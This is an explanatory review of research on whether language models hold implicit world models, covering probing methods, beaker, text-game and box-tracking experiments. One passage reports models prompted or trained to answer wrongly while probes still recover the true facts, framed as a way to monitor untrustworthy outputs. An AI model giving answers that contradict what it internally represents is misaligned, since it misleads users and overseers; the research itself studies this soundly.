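# Implicit world models in language models, and how coarse they are

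## What a world model is and how researchers look for one in a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers have found that they can read facts about the world from the numbers inside the network, including which box holds an object, roughly where a city lies, and which squares of a game board are occupied. The network is never given a map of the world or a diagram of the room where a story takes place. Many researchers therefore take these findings as evidence of an implicit world model, "implicit" because no engineer designed it and no part of the network is labeled as one. Researchers disagree about how much that term should cover, and about how detailed the world model is, whether its parts are consistent, whether it updates as events unfold, and whether it affects what the language model writes.

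### Next-token prediction, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts the network's weights (its internal settings, often billions of them) to make that token slightly more probable. The algorithm repeats this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The trained model generates text by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

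A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism brings in information from other tokens (in most current models, only earlier ones), and a second component transforms each list on its own. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe the result as a stream at each token, which every layer reads from and writes back to. The model computes its prediction, a set of probabilities, from the last layer's list at the last token.

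These lists are the model's activations, also called hidden states. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) examined Llama-2, a family of models from Meta whose lists range from 4,096 numbers per token in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. The activations differ with every text, while the weights stay fixed as the model processes it. If a model represents the fact that Anna has just left the kitchen, it therefore has to do so in the activations, so researchers look for a world model there.

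### Maps, orreries and simulators

A world model, in the broad sense used for experiments on language models, is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged or changes, which the system can use to make predictions. A state is how things stand at one moment, such as which object is in which box. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions on it before taking them.

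Many researchers want a narrower definition. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, notes that the term traditionally meant an explicit model of how an environment responds to actions, which an agent can run forward to plan, and that people now also apply it to internal representations with no separate part that can be run. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) treats learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables that generated the data. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives a formal criterion and illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner, in which a network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if its computation splits into two steps, one from the camera image to the robot's position on a simplified floor plan, and one from that position to the motor commands. The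 definition also includes checks that the floor plan is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task, because a loose enough reading would find a "model" of the input in almost anything.

In *Language Models as World Models*, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2024) treats world models as a matter of degree. He sorts them by the questions they can be used to answer and by how much work the user must do to get an answer. A printed map of the solar system can be used to answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as how much farther from the Sun Saturn is than Mercury, but it cannot show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank that moves the planets in step, can show their future positions. But its orbits are built into the gears, so it cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. That requires a simulator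 that computes the forces themselves, which takes much more computation and setup. Andreas places language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they produce ordinary text, and a little higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps.

Andreas argues that predicting text could produce at least a map because a story describes a world passing through a series of states. For example, "She gave it to him" implies, without stating, that he now has the thing and she does not. A predictor that worked out the state could rule out continuations that don't make sense. Andreas gives an example from 2020 in which OpenAI's GPT-3 failed to do this. In the story it received, Janet plans to buy Jack a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3 continued the story with Jack getting a top and Janet announcing that she would get him one. The continuation stayed on topic and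 kept the right characters, but it made no sense. Andreas says later models handle this example correctly.

Psychologists call a reader's mental picture of what a text describes a situation model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus illustrates the idea, without using the term, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He describes a reader of the children's book *Farmer Boy* gradually building up a picture of a boy, a wallet, a Mr. Thompson who slaps his pockets, and the relations among them. Marcus accepts that such models leave out most details, but he wants them to be stable and the reader to keep them up to date. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, a review of the debate, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell puts language models' ability to track who is doing what in a story roughly on the level of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system.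 She argues that language models track some changes in a story without representing the causes at work in the wider world.

### The dispute

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the strong view. In a passage quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, he argues that text "is actually a projection of the world", and that a network that learns to predict text accurately learns a compressed, abstract and usable representation of that world, including people's hopes and motives.

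On the other side, Mitchell names Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. She says this camp credits the success of language models mostly to "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of remembered training text. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning also wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Marcus argues more specifically that language models have no world models, which he defines as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of some set of entities. His main example is chess, where models that have read the rules and a huge number of games still make illegal moves once a game leaves familiar openings. (His examples involve ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.) The only solid contrary evidence he has seen comes from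 a network trained on the board game Othello. More recently, the cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) listed world modelling among the capabilities that lie outside language and argued that language alone will not produce thinking machines.

The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. Marcus wants something like a database, with an identifiable place that holds everything about Mr. Thompson. A list of 8,192 numbers will probably never meet that standard, however well it tracks Mr. Thompson, but a map in Andreas's sense has to meet a much lower one. Researchers also disagree about an empirical question, whether a model's predictions rely on some representation of the situation or come from a great many remembered patterns. An intermediate view is that models use what Quanta Magazine describes as "bags of heuristics", large collections of disconnected rules of thumb that together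 give mostly right answers and may contradict one another. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell leans toward this view and concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models is still missing.

### Testing by behaviour

The easiest test is to ask the model questions and grade its answers, but a model may answer well without having a world model. The test questions may have been in its training text. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems that were not in its training data. A test that measures some ability in people may also measure something else in a network. They give the example of stories about false beliefs. One researcher found that GPT-3 did as well on these as nine-year-old children, but when another made small changes to the stories, the scores fell sharply.

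Errors are ambiguous too. People make mistakes about things they understand well, and psychologists do not conclude from one mistake that the understanding is absent. Behaviour is ultimately what needs explaining, and well-designed questions can reveal a good deal about a model, but to find out how it arrives at an answer, researchers have to examine its internals.

### Probing

A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a language model's activations without changing the model's weights. To probe for latitude, for example, they run the names of thousands of cities through the model, save the activations at the last token of each name, and fit a formula that predicts latitude from those activations. They then test the formula on cities they held back.

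Gurnee and Tegmark use ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear formula:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

Here $A$ is a table of activations with one row per place, $Y$ holds the true coordinates, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $W$ holds the probe's weights, one for each pair of activation and coordinate. The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit chance patterns in its training cities.

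An invented example with one activation per city shows the arithmetic. Four training cities have activations of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and lie −20, −8, 12 and 16 degrees from the average latitude. Then $A^TA$ is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and $A^TY$ is 40 + 8 + 12 + 32 = 92. The probe's weight would be 92/10 = 9.2 without a penalty, but with $\lambda$ = 1.5 it is 92/(10 + 1.5) = 8. For three cities outside the training set, with activations of −1.5, 0.5 and 1, the probe predicts −12, 4 and 8 degrees. The true values are −15, 3 and 12.

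R² measures how good that is. It is the share of the variation in a quantity that a predictor accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the mean}}$$

The errors are −3, −1 and 4, so their squares add up to 26. The true latitudes have a mean of 0, and their squares add up to 378. R² is 1 − 26/378, or about 0.93. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the mean for every city. A very bad probe can score below 0 on held-out cities.

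A probe can predict latitude with a high R² even if the model doesn't represent latitude, because most of the variation in latitude across the globe is between countries. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if a model's activations recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could learn each country's latitude from its own training data and put every city at its country's centre.

### Whose knowledge is it?

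That worry is general, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the usual remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read parts of speech (45 labels, such as noun and verb) from ELMo, an earlier language model. They also set up a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary received a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

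| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network (one hidden layer) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise almost anything. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left accuracy on the real task at 97.2 and raised selectivity to 16.6. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion: probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but clearly more selective on the second. Largely because of these results, most work on world models relies on linear probes.

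Pimentel, Valvoda, Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks give each word only one label, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. They argue that this makes the control an oddly easy task that rewards pure memory. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, reports later work that found the alternative proposed by Pimentel and colleagues almost equivalent to control tasks in practice. He also notes that random labels suit properties of single words and are harder to extend to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea by using control labels that depend only on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, to check that its probes detect more than the position. Low selectivity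 leaves open what a probe exploited, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, so it does not refute a finding.

For claims about places, it is also important to compare the language model with static word embeddings. A static embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that occur near it, so "bank" gets the same list in a sentence about a river as in one about a cashier. Cities in the same region tend to appear near similar words, so word counts alone may capture some geography, and Andreas notes that map-like structure can be decoded from methods older than neural language models. If a probe recovers a map from static embeddings nearly as well as from a language model, the map is weak evidence for anything beyond which words occur together. The comparison is much less useful for changing states, because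 a fixed list cannot reflect that a door locked two sentences ago is now open.

### From readable to used

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. On the philosophical account they follow, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and can be wrong. Probing gives evidence only about the first condition.

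Belinkov collects experiments showing that this problem occurs in practice. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and found that removing a property that a probe read easily sometimes did little harm to the model's predictions. By contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's grammar on hard examples by using a probe to adjust its activations for subject-verb agreement. Whether a model uses a property that a probe can read therefore varies by property and has to be tested in each case.

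A failed probe does not prove that the network fails to represent a property, because the researcher has to choose the property in advance and may describe it in a way the network does not use. Andreas also describes relations, such as which person runs which company, that models handle well even though a linear readout fails.

To test whether a model uses a supposed representation, researchers intervene by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. One common form of intervention is activation patching, which Millière and Buckner explain with capital cities. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that the answer depends on.

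Researchers can also edit a model's activations along the direction that a probe has found. Andreas's group subtracted the encoding of "works for Google" from the activations for Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and added the encoding of "works for Apple". The model then wrote about Pichai at Apple, in some cases where stating the new employer in the text had failed. This is much better evidence than a probe's score, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce that particular change. The edit is still imprecise. It left the representation of Google unchanged, so a question about Google's chief executive would still bring up Pichai. When the group edited "fork" into a tool for chopping wood, the model rated the fork as more likely to have a handle, which is reasonable, but also as more likely to have a property of trees.

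### Four kinds of coarseness

A world model can be poor in several ways, such as having Pichai end up running two companies. Its coarseness is how far it falls short in resolution, consistency, updating and use.

Resolution is how fine the detail is. A tourist map that shows the main streets but no house numbers has low resolution, but it is good enough for finding the cathedral.

Consistency means that the parts fit together. If a passer-by says that the station is north of the museum, the museum is north of the park, and the park is north of the station, no town can match that description, even if any one of the directions might get a visitor to the right place.

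Updating refers to whether the model changes when the situation does. For example, someone who sees a flatmate finish the milk but later goes to the fridge for some had a correct picture of what was in the fridge and failed to update it.

A language model uses its picture of the world if its output depends on that picture. A driver can hear that a bridge is closed, tell others, and still turn towards it ten minutes later out of habit. Marcus reports the same pattern in ChatGPT, which explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight but tried to make that move in a game.

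A system can do well on one of the four criteria and badly on another, and no single test covers them all. A probe's R² mostly measures resolution. It is very weak evidence of consistency, because fitting a formula to one city at a time doesn't test whether the distances between cities add up. To test updating, researchers need texts in which something changes. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, or at least a task that the model could not do without it.

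## Beakers and rooms: reading the state of objects from activations

In a text game, a chest contains a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although the text doesn't say so, and it would no longer make sense for someone to take an apple out of it. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used this example in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* to ask whether a language model's activations encode only what the text says about the key or also the consequence for the chest. Their study was one of the earliest attempts to read a changing situation from a model trained on text, and later researchers have both built on it and disputed it.

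### Two small worlds

The researchers needed texts for which they knew the true state after every step, and they took them from two existing collections.

Alchemy involves seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text opens by listing the contents of every beaker in a fixed form ("the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has…"), followed by instructions that people wrote for draining, pouring or mixing them. A reader can therefore work out what is in each beaker at any point. There were 3,657 sequences for training and 245 for testing.

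TextWorld generates text adventure games. The text describes a room and the objects in it, then alternates between the player's commands and the game's responses. The facts to recover are properties (the door is locked) and relations (the key is in the chest). A player may not have looked everywhere yet, so each fact can be true, false or unknown. The rooms have the same layout in every game, but the objects move around.

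The two language models, BART and T5, are tiny by current standards, with 139 million and 220 million weights. Each has an encoder, which turns a text into activations, and a decoder, which writes new text from those activations. In the encoder, unlike in most current models, each word's activations depend on the words after it as well as those before it. An instruction five sentences later can therefore change the activations for "the third beaker has 4 blue".

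Both models had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text (pretraining). Li and colleagues then trained them further on one of the two domains (fine-tuning) to predict what came next, such as the next instruction. Finally, they trained a linear probe on the encoder's activations. Only the probe received the true states as training labels.

### One beaker, step by step

Suppose the opening list includes "the third beaker has 4 blue", and a later instruction is "Drain 2 from beaker 3." The correct fact is now that the third beaker has 2 blue. The procedure for reading it goes as follows:

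1. The encoder processes the whole text. The opening description of the third beaker takes up eight tokens ("the", "third", "be", "aker", "has", "4", "blue" and a comma), and the researchers average their activations into one list of numbers, $h$.
2. The researchers write out each possible content as a sentence, such as "the third beaker has 2 blue" or "the third beaker has 3 red". They run each sentence through the same encoder and average its activations into a list $e_{v,c}$, where $v$ is the amount and $c$ the colour.
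3. The probe transforms $h$ and compares the result with every candidate. The candidate with the highest score is the probe's answer:

$$(\hat{v}, \hat{c}) = \arg\max_{v,c}\; e_{v,c} \cdot (W h + b)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Training sets the values of $W$ and $b$. In this example, the probe is right only if "2 blue" scores higher than "4 blue", the beaker's description in the text.

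The probe is more accurate when it uses the model's own encoding of the candidate sentences. When Li and colleagues replaced that encoding with a hand-built code for positions, colours and amounts, the share of beakers that the probe read correctly from BART fell from 75.0% to 45.7%.

For TextWorld, they average over all mentions of an object, and the probe gives each proposition three scores, for true, false and unknown.

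### Single objects and whole states

Li and colleagues report two measures. The entity score is the share of objects (or pairs of objects) for which the probe gets every fact right. The state score is the share of situations for which it gets every fact about every object right. All figures in the table are percentages. Where two are given, the first is for BART and the second for T5.

| What the prediction is based on | Alchemy, entity | Alchemy, state | TextWorld, entity | TextWorld, state |
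|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned model | 75.0 / 75.5 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 95.2 / 96.9 | 48.7 / 53.8 |
| Pretrained only | 69.3 / 74.1 | 1.1 / 4.3 | 91.1 / 94.3 | 23.2 / 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained model (random weights) | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No model: assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| No model: most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

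Pretraining on ordinary text accounts for most of the advantage over an untrained network. T5 reaches 74.1% on single beakers without fine-tuning on Alchemy, while a network with random weights reaches 64.9%. But a rule that ignores every instruction and repeats the opening list gets 62.7%, so the best probe beats it by only about 13 points.

The state scores are much lower than the entity scores. Some drop is inevitable, because a state counts as correct only if the probe gets all seven beakers right. If the probe's errors on T5 were independent, this would happen 0.755⁷, or about 14%, of the time, and the actual figure was 14.3%. The same calculation for BART gives 13%, and the actual figure was 7.6%. The calculation is rough, since some beakers are harder than others, but it gives no sign that the separate readings constrain one another. The probe reads each beaker on its own, so it can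 easily report that poured liquid has left one beaker without arriving in another.

The linear probe may partly explain that. Li and colleagues also trained a BART decoder, which is far more powerful, to write out the final state from the encoder's activations, and it got 53.5% of whole Alchemy states right. The same method scored 0% on a randomly initialised network. So the activations contained more information about the state than a linear probe could extract, although the decoder may have worked out some of the state itself.

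In TextWorld, the probe on BART was almost always right about whether something was open (0.04% errors) and usually right about what was inside what (1.2%). It did worst on directions between rooms, such as whether the kitchen is east of the bedroom (11.8%), even though the layout was the same in every game. Li and colleagues suggest that directions are less explicit in the text. A command to put the key in the drawer gives the key's location, but working out the kitchen's position may require combining a "go east" with a room description far from it in the text.

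### Where in the text the information sits

Li and colleagues trained separate probes on single tokens to find out which words encode a beaker's state. The accuracies appear in slides for a talk by Andreas, posted by the French linguistics network GDR LIFT (2021). On BART, a probe on the first word of a beaker's opening description ("the") recovers the final state 39.4% of the time. Accuracy rises to 58.5% at "has", 68.6% at the amount and 74.3% at the colour. It falls to 34.5% at the colour word of the next beaker, hardly better than the 32.4% from always guessing the most frequent state. The information is therefore local to the description of the right beaker. The comparison with the next beaker is a useful control, because a probe that relied only on general patterns in the instructions should have done about as well there.

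The TextWorld results fail the same control. When the researchers read an object's state from mentions of a different, randomly chosen object, the entity score fell only from 94.6% to 93.2% for T5 and from 91.3% to 88.9% for BART. Either the model spreads information about the room over all the objects in it, or much of the score comes from facts that are easy to guess.

### Editing the state

To test whether the models use this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations and looked at what the decoder produced next. They used instructions generated from templates for this test, so that a program could check the results.

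In one example, a list says that the third beaker has 4 blue and the fourth has 2 red. One text continues with "drain 4 from beaker 3", and a second with "drain 2 from beaker 4". The researchers encode both texts. In the first text's activations, they replace the ones for the opening description of the fourth beaker with the matching activations from the second text. No single text produced this mixture, but if the activations for each description represent what its beaker now holds, both beakers should count as empty. The decoder should then avoid instructions that drain, pour or mix the contents of either one.

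With the mixed activations, 75.4% of T5's instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure rose from 20.4% and 16.1% to 57.7%. The edit is imperfect, since T5 did better with unedited activations, when 93.0% and 87.2% of its instructions were possible with the one emptied beaker. Still, the models' output depends on the activations where the probe finds the state.

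### The objection: unchanged and empty beakers

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, checked which beakers the probe had got right in the Alchemy results. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the states that Li and colleagues probed were identical to the opening list. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had held something was now empty. Kim and Schuster count these as trivial too, because the result can be predicted from an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" alone. That leaves only 12.4% in which a beaker had new contents that a reader would have to work out.

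| Beakers | Share of cases | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or empty | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| New contents | 12.4% | 3.1% |

The beaker that goes from 4 blue to 2 blue is one of the second kind, so the probe would almost certainly get it wrong.

The error analysis by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On BART, their probe gave the wrong state for 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. Of its wrong answers, 36.8% repeated the initial state and the other 63.2% were "empty". In practice, the probe output either the initial state or "empty" and almost never a new amount or colour.

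Kim and Schuster make similar points about the other two experiments. In TextWorld, many propositions are true in every game (the chest drawer is always in the bedroom), and a baseline that gives the most common answer from the training data gets 88.5% without using the text. In the editing experiment, the drained beaker always ended up empty, so a model that treated every "drain" as emptying the beaker, even when some liquid should be left, would have produced the same result.

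This leaves almost no evidence, at least from linear probes, that these models work out the new contents of a beaker. The decoder's 53.5% does not supply that evidence either, because states average fewer than one beaker with new contents, and a decoder could get many whole states right without calculating a new amount.

But tracking the emptied beakers is harder than "trivial" suggests. To represent that the fourth beaker is empty, the model has to connect the instruction with the fourth beaker in the opening list and revise its activations there. The two sets of figures together imply that the probe read roughly four in five emptied beakers correctly, while a rule that nothing ever changes would get all of them wrong. The edit also still shows that the models use this information. In TextWorld, the probe's 96.9% means 3.1% errors against the baseline's 11.5%, a real improvement but a much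 less striking one than 96.9% suggests. So these models did some updating, but it was very coarse. They registered that a beaker had been emptied, but there is little evidence that they tracked how much was in it.

The training task may be part of the reason. A model that predicts the next instruction benefits more from knowing which beakers are empty, because nobody can drain an empty beaker, than from knowing whether a beaker holds 2 units or 3. In a 2024 paper, Li, Cao and Cheung ask whether language models keep an abstracted version of the world's state instead of a complete one. They distinguish abstractions that help predict future states from ones that keep only what is needed to reach a goal. A probe for the complete state could score badly on a model that had kept everything its task required.

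Kim and Schuster left open whether the low score came from the set-up or a real lack of ability, and they designed a new test with objects in boxes to find out.

### Who does what: propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read facts from the activations of a much larger model, Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. Each of their texts describes two people and gives each person's country, occupation and favourite food, six facts in all. The experiments test whether the model links each fact to the right person. They do not test updating, because nothing changes during a text.

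If a text says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, finding "nurse" and "physicist" in the activations isn't enough, because the same words would be there if the jobs were swapped. Feng and colleagues therefore split the task in two. One set of linear probes goes through the tokens and picks out names, countries, occupations and foods. A second step then matches each attribute with a name, using a measure of how strongly two tokens' activations $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are bound together:

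$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t$$

Here $U$ selects 50 directions from the 5,120-dimensional activations, and $S$ weights each one. For "nurse", the probe compares $d$ for Greg and Laura and predicts the name with the higher value.

The researchers also exchanged two people's activations along only these 50 directions, and the model then answered questions as if the two had swapped countries. This worked even when the text included a third person, although the researchers had found the directions using texts about two people. Exchanging activations along random directions did not have this effect.

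They trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories with the same content and Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model directly ("What is the occupation of John?"). The table gives the share of texts with all six facts right, followed by the overlap. The overlap is the number of correct predicted facts divided by the number of distinct facts in the true and predicted sets combined, so five facts right and one wrong gives 5/7, or 0.71.

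| Text | Probe: all six right | Probe: overlap | Model's answers: all six right | Model's answers: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

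As with the beakers, single facts are easier to recover than complete sets. Some of the loss comes from the first step, before any matching. The food probe found the right foods in only 58% of Spanish texts.

The last two rows are the most informative. When a model is told to answer the opposite, its answers are wrong but the probe's readings don't change. A model trained to give wrong answers in Spanish gets every fact wrong when asked, but the probe still recovers most of the facts. Feng and colleagues found a similar difference with gender stereotypes: the model's answers followed the stereotype for an occupation more than its activations did. In these cases the model had the right information but gave answers that didn't match it, so the errors came from how it used the information rather than from a coarse representation. Feng and colleagues conclude that probes could help people monitor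 a model whose answers can't be trusted.

The method doesn't yet extend far beyond two people. When a text mentioned three, the binding measure did not clearly separate the second from the third, and Feng and colleagues say their methods may be too noisy for such cases. They leave changes of state to future research.

A more recent result suggests that when a situation changes, the activations may hold no complete state to read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined how language models handle texts with several changes in a row. It found that they collect and combine the relevant pieces at the last token, once the question is known, rather than building up the state of the world step by step as the text goes on.

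This fits the design of most current models. Unlike T5's encoder, they cannot revise the activations for "the third beaker has 4 blue" when a later instruction changes the beaker. They must store the change elsewhere or compute it when a question requires it. In the second case, a probe for the contents of all seven beakers, applied before the question, could find very little even if the model later answers correctly.

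## Objects moved between boxes: how models update a state

Kim and Schuster replaced the beakers with boxes of objects so that a model could no longer score well by using shortcuts. Other researchers have since used the same setup to study how a model arrives at its answer.

### Seven boxes and twelve operations

Each text opens by listing the contents of seven boxes, which hold up to three objects each. Twelve operations follow, each of which puts new objects into a box, removes some, or moves some to another box. After the opening list and after every operation, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 3 contains" for each box. One text therefore yields 7 × 13 = 91 questions. An answer is right only if it names every object in the box and nothing else.

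A program writes the texts, choosing at random from 100 nouns such as "book", "rock" and "brain". General knowledge about where things usually are is no help, and no single instruction reveals what a box contains at the end. An invented example with three boxes shows what the questions demand:

| Text | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | key | cup, coin | rope |
| Move the cup from Box 2 to Box 1. | key, cup | coin | rope |
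| Put the bell into Box 2. | key, cup | coin, bell | rope |
| Remove the key from Box 1. | cup | coin, bell | rope |

A model can answer the question about Box 3 without any tracking, by copying the opening description. For Box 2, it has to remove the cup, keep the coin and add the bell. Copying gives an entirely wrong answer for Box 1, which loses the key it started with and gains a cup.

Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately for boxes whose contents differ from the opening description. They also break accuracy down by the number of operations that affected the box. They compare each model with a random baseline that chooses at most three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the box. For Box 1, the baseline would choose only from the key and the cup, so it is much harder to beat than one that chooses from every object in the text.

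### GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and T5

Kim and Schuster tested two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each prompt included two worked examples. Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description, so it did well on boxes that ended with the same contents they started with and scored close to zero on the others. GPT-3 did much the same, but less reliably, because the operations caused it to make mistakes even when repeating the description would have been correct.

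Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the guesser on changed boxes. Its accuracy fell as operations accumulated, but after seven operations on the same box it got the full contents right more than 25% of the time. Its accuracy dropped only slightly when the worked examples used different objects and phrasing ("Container A" instead of "Box 1"), so it wasn't just filling in a pattern from those examples.

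Two other versions were harder. In one, some instructions moved "the contents" of a box without listing them. In the other, there might be a big brain and a small brain, and an instruction would mention only "the brain" if the box it referred to held just one. A reader has to know the current state to understand these instructions. GPT-3.5 started above the guesser on both versions but quickly fell towards the guesser's level as the number of operations grew.

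Kim and Schuster also fine-tuned T5, the better of the two models in the beaker experiments, on the boxes task. Its answers were almost all correct when the test texts resembled the training texts. After training on texts with at most two operations, it still got more than 45% of answers right on longer ones. Changing the wording between training and test lowered its accuracy much more, and when the test texts were both longer and worded differently, it did no better than the guesser. A T5 with random initial weights, trained on the same texts, answered almost every question that the box was empty. So T5 can learn to track contents, and its pretraining matters, but what it learned depended heavily on how the instructions were phrased.

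### Training on code

GPT-3.5's training data included a large amount of computer code, while GPT-3's was mostly ordinary text. Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained the difference. Knowing the current value of a variable often helps to predict the next line of a program, and programs change those values frequently. One GPT-3.5 model trained on code but not on human feedback also beat the GPT-3 models. But OpenAI had published little about how it trained any of these models.

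Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested the idea on models with better-documented training. They compared base models with versions that the same developer had trained further on code, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama. The code-trained version was clearly better for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion weights and for DeepSeek at 7 billion, but the gains were small for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and for Google's Gemma. The best model overall, Code Llama 70B with further training to follow instructions, got 64.9% of answers right for boxes that at least one operation had affected.

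Extra training on mathematics raised Code Llama 34B's score on the affected boxes only from 45.5% to 47.9%. An older Llama model with 7 billion weights shows why these boxes should be reported separately. It got 97.9% of the untouched boxes right and 4.3% of the affected ones, for an overall score of 28.7%. Those figures imply that about 26% of the questions were about untouched boxes, so a model that could only copy would get roughly that share right.

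The comparison suggests that training on code helps, but the gain could also come from the extra training itself. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2, and no model in the study received the same amount of extra ordinary text. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) uses results on natural stories to argue that a model needs neither code nor billions of weights. The question matters less for current models, because developers now routinely include code in pretraining.

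*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, by Tang, Zhao and colleagues, gives more recent scores on a reworded version of the task. Each figure is the percentage of answers with exactly the right contents. The prompts included two worked examples and asked for the contents of either one box or all seven.

| Operations affecting the box | Code Llama 13B, one box | Code Llama 13B, all boxes | Llama 3.1 70B, one box | Llama 3.1 70B, all boxes |
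|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 20.4 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 37.6 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 12.3 | 72.0 | 74.3 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 23.3 | 65.5 | 73.3 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 69.4 | 64.0 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 16.7 | 67.4 | 76.8 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 57.3 | 55.3 |

Llama 3.1, from 2024, is far better than the models of 2023, but its accuracy still declines. Its accuracy also depends on the prompt. With no worked examples and only the text to complete, Llama 3.1 got just 28.8% right after a single operation.

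### How a model links an object to its box

Before a model can update the contents of a box, it has to represent which object is in which box. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model does this by attaching matching tags, called binding IDs, to the activations for an object and its box. If the text says that the apple is in Box 1 and the key is in Box 2, the activations for "apple" and "Box 1" share one tag, and those for "key" and "Box 2" share another. When a question mentions Box 2, the model looks for the object with the same tag.

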